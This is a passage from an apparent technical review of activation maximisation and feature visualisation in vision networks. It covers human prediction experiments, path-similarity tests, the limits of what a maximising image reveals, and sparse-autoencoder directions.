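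Changes to a photograph can also strongly affect neural responses while being barely visible. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) altered photographs to raise the activity of one IT site without changing that of its neighbours. One site responded to ordinary photographs with between 54 and 294 spikes per second. The altered photographs raised its response to 514 on average, although the researchers describe the changes as nearly imperceptible. The measured effects were smaller than their model had predicted.

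The model also predicted that no single fixed change would work if added to every photograph, so each photograph needed its own. If that holds for image features in general, pasting the same faint stripes over many photographs would not raise a coordinate by the same amount in each.

The 514 spikes are the more important result for prominence because they show that a neuron can be driven far above its normal range without a change that people would readily notice. The same is true of a high R(x)_i in a standard network. Researchers can therefore use neural recordings to check whether a feature's strength rises in regular steps, but only viewers can judge how strongly it shows.

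## Do the images show what a coordinate responds to in ordinary photographs?

If an optimised image shows what a coordinate responds to, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the coordinate will react to new photographs. Researchers can test this by showing people optimised images for a coordinate and asking which of two photographs activates it more. They usually compare the results with those of people who instead see the photographs that activate the coordinate most. Santurkar and colleagues used such photographs to check their own visualisations by eye.

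### Choosing the photograph that activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran this test on channels inside GoogLeNet. They made their optimised images with the regularised method from *Feature Visualization*, maximising a channel's average over all positions, which has the same form as R(x)_i.

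In each trial, a participant saw reference images that activated the channel strongly and others that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The ten participants in the main experiment were right in 82 ± 4 per cent of trials with optimised reference images and in 92 ± 2 per cent with natural ones. Without reference images, they were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They were more often confident with natural images than with optimised ones, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

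If people either know the answer or guess, their accuracy is (1 + k)/2, where k is the share of trials in which they know. On that assumption, participants knew the answer in 64 per cent of trials with optimised images and 84 per cent with natural ones. The optimised images were clearly informative, but participants guessed more than twice as often with them as with natural images.

A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking, and experts did no better than lay people. With a single reference image, accuracy fell to 65 per cent for optimised images and 73 per cent for natural ones. The choice of channels does not explain the gap either, since participants scored only slightly better on channels hand-picked for their clear visualisations than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

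The task was deliberately easy because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's activation. It may also have favoured natural images because participants could match them to the new photographs by subject. If all the natural reference images show birds and one of the new photographs does too, a participant can choose that photograph without knowing whether the channel responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky.

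### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which this kind of matching is less useful. They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a plain 90-by-90-pixel square covering part of it. They placed the square where it left the activation lowest in one copy and highest in the other. Participants chose the copy that activated the channel more. Both copies show the same subject, so participants need to know which part of the photograph activates the channel.

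The experiment involved 323 crowd workers, with a separate group of 50 who passed the quality checks for each condition. Depending on the condition, participants saw nine optimised images, nine natural ones, a mixture, natural images blurred outside the most important patch, or no reference images. The researchers also calculated how well some simple rules would do.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
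|---|---|
| Participants, no reference images | 60% |
| Participants, optimised images | 67% |
| Participants, natural, mixed or blurred images | 66–67% |
| Rule: pick the copy that leaves the main object visible | 63% |
| Rule: pick the copy whose square covers the more uniform area | 63% |

(The paper's abstract gives 68 per cent for optimised images.)

All four kinds of reference image helped a little, and none was significantly better than the others. Lack of effort by the crowd workers is unlikely to explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher. However, the test is coarse, because the square covers 16 per cent of a standard 224-by-224 image and can hide several features at once. In some trials the two copies also gave similar activations, and people tended to do worse when the activations differed little.

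### Does a robust network do better?

Both experiments used only GoogLeNet, a standard network. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the first task again with nine networks, including a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They picked 84 units at random from each network and recruited at least 63 participants per network for each kind of reference image. They tested optimised images on only seven networks because they found no method they trusted to make them for the two vision transformers.

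With natural images, people scored about 80 per cent for every network. The robust ResNet-50's optimised images helped significantly more than the standard ResNet-50's, and more than those of every other network except GoogLeNet. Natural images were still far more helpful, even for the robust network. (The paper plots the accuracies for each network but does not list them.)

This is better evidence for the benefit of adversarial training than the researchers' impressions of their pictures, because the participants had to use the images to make predictions. However, Zimmermann and colleagues used regularisers for all seven networks, so they did not test the plain maximisation that Santurkar and colleagues proposed for robust networks. The regularisers may have narrowed the gap between the two ResNet-50s, as averaging over altered views did for the CLIP networks. The units also came from layers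 throughout each network, so few can have been coordinates of the final representation.

The good scores depended on an easy choice between photographs from the extremes of a unit's activation. For the standard ResNet-50 and a CLIP-trained version, the researchers repeated the test with new photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. These are still near the top of the range, but about 12,800 ImageNet training photographs activate the unit more strongly. Accuracy fell almost to chance with optimised images and also dropped sharply with natural images. People who had learned what the most extreme images look like could therefore predict little about photographs slightly lower in the range. The harder test did not include the robust network.

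Participants also found it hard to tell when an optimised image had helped them. Confident answers were more often correct for almost all networks when participants saw natural images, but for two networks at most when they saw optimised images.

### Measures that do not need participants

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would cost about $25,000, so Zimmermann and colleagues released their data to help others develop automatic measures. They tried two simple predictors, how concentrated a unit's response is within an image and how rarely the unit responds, but neither had a meaningful relationship with how well people understood the unit.

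Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, had more success using the path of the optimisation to predict how easily people understand a unit. They started from the 20 photographs that most activated each of 84 GoogLeNet units and measured the angle between successive gradients. Units whose gradient turned less at the start tended to be easier to understand, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and accuracy. The relationship weakened when they included all 512 steps. A second measure, the path's distance from a straight line between the first and last images, showed no relationship. They call this preliminary evidence, and a correlation of −0.36 is too weak to judge individual units.

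Activation is a poor measure of how clear an image is. In their model of the brain's face area, Bladon and Bent found that the run with the highest predicted response did not produce the clearest face. They recommend comparing several runs and choosing by eye. That may give a clearer picture, but it also lets the viewer's expectations influence the choice.

The CLIP scores that Görgün and colleagues used measure whether an image is recognisable as its intended class, but a coordinate has no class label to compare the image with. Even for a class, a recognisable image may not help anyone predict how the network will respond to a new photograph. Görgün and colleagues note that the field lacks comprehensive benchmarks and clearly defined metrics.

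### Do optimised images take the same path through the network?

An image can give a unit a high value by activating very different earlier-layer units than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues looked for this in GoogLeNet. They used class logits instead of hidden units because we know from a logit's label what it should respond to. They made ten regularised images for each of ten random classes and compared the activations with those from correctly classified photographs.

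For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations caused by two images. They then rescaled the results:

(s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

where s_vis is the average correlation between an optimised image and photographs of its class, s_same that between two photographs of the same class, and s_diff that between photographs of different classes. A value of 1 means that an optimised cat activates the layer as a typical cat photograph does. A value of 0 means that its activations are no closer to a cat photograph's than a flower's or an aeroplane's are.

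The result was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. They also tested whether any unfamiliar images would score as low, using photographs from two other datasets, one of which shared no classes with ImageNet. Except in the last few layers, these photographs resembled others of their own class more than the optimised images resembled ImageNet photographs.

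The finding seriously undermines the idea that an optimised image is simply a clearer photograph, but it does not show that the image has the wrong subject. The test compares activations position by position, so an image covered in copies of a cat's face can score low even if it activates the same channels as a photograph with a single cat in the middle. A high score would not guarantee a correct interpretation either. If a unit responds to grass but its visualisation shows a realistic cow on grass, the image could score high and still lead people to think the unit detects cows.

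Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who can modify a network, even a robust one, can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its accuracy on photographs.

### Why accentuated photographs do better

In *Feature Accentuation*, Hamblin and colleagues applied a similar test to images that start from photographs. They took 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes and altered each one to raise GoogLeNet's logit for its class, using penalty weights of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. They then measured how closely each result's activations correlated with those of photographs of the same class, excluding the one it started from.

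With a moderate penalty, the activations of the accentuated images correlated with those of the photographs more strongly than the photographs' activations did with each other. Without a penalty, the accentuated images' activations became more like those of ordinary feature visualisations. With a very strong penalty, the correlation stayed high in early layers but fell in later ones. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no single average for the improvement.

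Hamblin and colleagues call the best images "super-natural", but an image can score higher than real photographs for a simple statistical reason. Suppose each photograph's activations are the sum of a pattern shared by the class and an equally strong pattern of its own. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.50, while the shared pattern alone has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each photograph. An image that exaggerates what is typical of a class can therefore score higher than the photographs on this measure without being a more faithful explanation.

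The method also benefits from starting with a photograph of the right class and from a penalty that directly discourages changes to an early layer. The experiment shows that optimisation can change an image without pushing it off the usual path, but it doesn't show that the added details are the ones that mattered in the original photograph.

Neither team ran its path comparison on a robust network. Geirhos and colleagues observed that optimised images and photographs produced more similar activation ranges in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than in a standard one. For some units, a photograph produced a slightly higher value than the optimised image. This suggests that maximisation exceeds the normal range by less in robust networks, but images that produce similar final values can still produce different activations in earlier layers.

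### What a maximum reveals about a function

There is also a mathematical limit on what an optimised image can reveal. Geirhos and colleagues consider a function f that gives each image a value between 0 and 1. They ask how well someone could predict f(x) for a new image x if they knew the images with the lowest and highest values, x_min and x_max, and the values themselves, f_min and f_max. Gradient ascent provides less information than this, since it may reach only a local maximum.

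Always guessing halfway between f_min and f_max gives an error of at most

(f_max − f_min)/2

The theorem shows that no method of using the four pieces of information can guarantee a smaller error. For any method and any function f, there is another function with the same lowest and highest images and values for which the error is at least this large for some x. This holds for functions in general, for neural networks, for networks that minimise their average error on some dataset, and for functions made of linear pieces, such as ReLU networks. A second theorem shows that the person can't even be sure whether f(x) is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

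An example with two pixels, p and q, shows why. Consider two units:

f₁ = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − q)

f₂ = 0.01p + 0.99(1 − q)

Both f₁ and f₂ have their maximum of 1 when p is white and q is black, and their minimum of 0 when p is black and q is white. Their visualisations are therefore identical. But if both pixels are white, f₁ is 0.99 and f₂ is 0.01. The maximising image shows which way to change each pixel to raise the function's value, but not how much each pixel affects that value.

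This example loses information because each pixel is limited separately. If the limit were on the norm of the whole image, as in the early work of Erhan and colleagues, the best image would be proportional to the weights and would show which pixel mattered more. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could similarly help for such simple functions. This does not extend to deep networks, whose response to one pixel depends on the others.

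A limit on how steeply the function can rise helps only if it is strict enough. If f can change by at most L per unit of distance, the impossibility result still applies whenever

2(f_max − f_min) ≤ L · ‖x_max − x_min‖

Suppose the two images are 150 apart and L is 1. The largest possible rise between them is 150, so the actual rise must exceed 75 for the limit to guarantee a better prediction. Adversarial training tends to make a network less steep, but it doesn't provide a known L that holds for all images, so this exception provides no guarantee for robust networks.

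The theorem describes the worst case and does not show that trained networks contain many pairs of units like f₁ and f₂. Borowski and colleagues found that people do much better than chance on extreme photographs. Geirhos and colleagues accept both results. Training may tend to produce functions that people interpret correctly, but nobody knows how to tell in advance whether a particular unit computes such a function. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer natural images, since its argument applies equally to the photographs with the highest activations.

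### Responses that one image leaves out

An optimised image shows one way to produce a very high value, but the coordinate may also respond fairly strongly to something else. Suppose a coordinate has the value 10 for photographs of fur, 7 for photographs of grass, and less than 7 for all others. The maximising image might show only fur. But if 100 of 10,000 photographs show fur and 2,000 others show grass, about 95 per cent of the photographs with a value of 7 or more show grass.

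Olah and colleagues examined one unit in a middle layer of GoogLeNet. Its simple visualisation showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set of optimised images included some without eyes and one with upward curves, so they concluded that the unit responded mainly to fur texture. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

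The researchers used the varied images, not just the first one, to form a new hypothesis, which they then tested on photographs. Photographs also let a researcher inspect any part of the activation range, including moderate values that gradient ascent normally passes through on its way to the maximum.

### Units that mix several concepts

Sometimes the different responses have no obvious theme. For example, the varied images for unit 55, a channel in a later layer of GoogLeNet, showed cats, foxes and cars. A visualisation showing only a cat would be correct about one of the unit's responses but misleading about the unit as a whole. One blending all three could be even harder to interpret, since it might suggest a single strange object. Olah and colleagues took such cases as a sign that single neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

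One alternative is to maximise a direction, a weighted combination of coordinates:

maximise v · R(x) over x

A single coordinate is the special case where the direction v has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Olah and colleagues added a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron, and the resulting image was a black-and-white mosaic. But they said they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions in general.

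*Probing the Probes* uses directions for concepts that researchers defined in advance. Its objective divides by the length of the activation vector, so an image scores well when its activations point in the concept's direction, whatever their size. The regularised images for six concepts showed exaggerated features related to those concepts and broadly agreed with the most typical photographs. Researchers must know which concept they are looking for, so this approach is less useful for finding out what an unlabelled coordinate means.

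A sparse autoencoder can propose directions without labels. It typically rewrites a layer's activations, a, as

z = max(0, E·a + b), with a ≈ D·z

where E, b and D are learned, and z is a longer list of numbers called latents. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction that uses only a few non-zero latents. Ideally, the cats, foxes and cars that all activate unit 55 would then have separate latents, each with its own visualisation.

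*SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximisation to such latents, choosing those dominant for a particular class. The optimisation is the same as for a neuron, apart from the quantity it maximises. Yamauchi and colleagues found that sparse features greatly improved their results for a vision transformer but not for ResNet-50. However, a latent is part of an auxiliary network's description of the layer, and a high-scoring image still shows only one extreme of its response. If the autoencoder combines two concepts in one latent, visualising it has the same problem as before.

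### Adding a feature does not show that it was there

Gradient ascent from a photograph shows what would make the coordinate respond more, which is easily confused with what the coordinate already detects in the photograph. For example, when Hamblin and colleagues accentuated a photograph of an iguana towards "school bus", the result showed how to raise that logit, but not which parts of the original photograph already contributed to it.

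The first thing to check is the coordinate's value in the unaltered photograph, R(x₀)_i. If it is zero, nothing in the photograph activated the coordinate, however convincing the finished image looks. A positive value needs to be compared with the coordinate's values for other photographs, because coordinates can have different scales. Even a high value does not show which part of the photograph caused it, so Hamblin and colleagues combined accentuation with heatmaps.

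They also checked that the added details depend on what the network has learned. Starting from a photograph of a junco, a small bird, they accentuated four bird classes while replacing the weights of more and more layers with random numbers. The method first changed the photograph in seemingly arbitrary ways, and eventually left it unchanged. The test rules out that the method draws the same bird whatever the weights are, but it doesn't show that the features were in the original photograph, since the school bus would also depend on the trained weights.

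### Causes and correlates

Unlike collecting photographs, optimisation can separate what causes a response from what merely tends to appear with the cause. Suppose a unit responds to feathers but not to beaks. Nearly all the photographs that activate it most would show birds with both. Adding a beak to an optimised image wouldn't raise the activation, so gradient ascent wouldn't push the pixels towards one. Olah and colleagues give this as a main reason to optimise images instead of searching a dataset. Zhou and colleagues add that searching a large dataset for every unit takes a lot of computation and can still miss informative images.

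This advantage applies most clearly to plain optimisation. A strong image prior can add a beak to an image of feathers because the two usually occur together, even if the unit ignores beaks. Robust networks are promising because their images can be recognisable without such a prior, although the network itself may have learned feathers and beaks as one feature.

Researchers can also learn what causes an activation by altering photographs. They can cover the beak and measure the activation, then do the same for the feathers. Zimmermann and colleagues created their occlusion task this way, and the same method would directly test an explanation suggested by an optimised image.

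If people could use the causal information in optimised images, those images should have helped them more on that task than natural images did, but the two were equally helpful. Showing people a mixture of the two gave no advantage either. This counts against the practical value of the regularised GoogLeNet images tested. Plain maximisation in a robust network remains an open question, because the occlusion experiment did not include a robust network.
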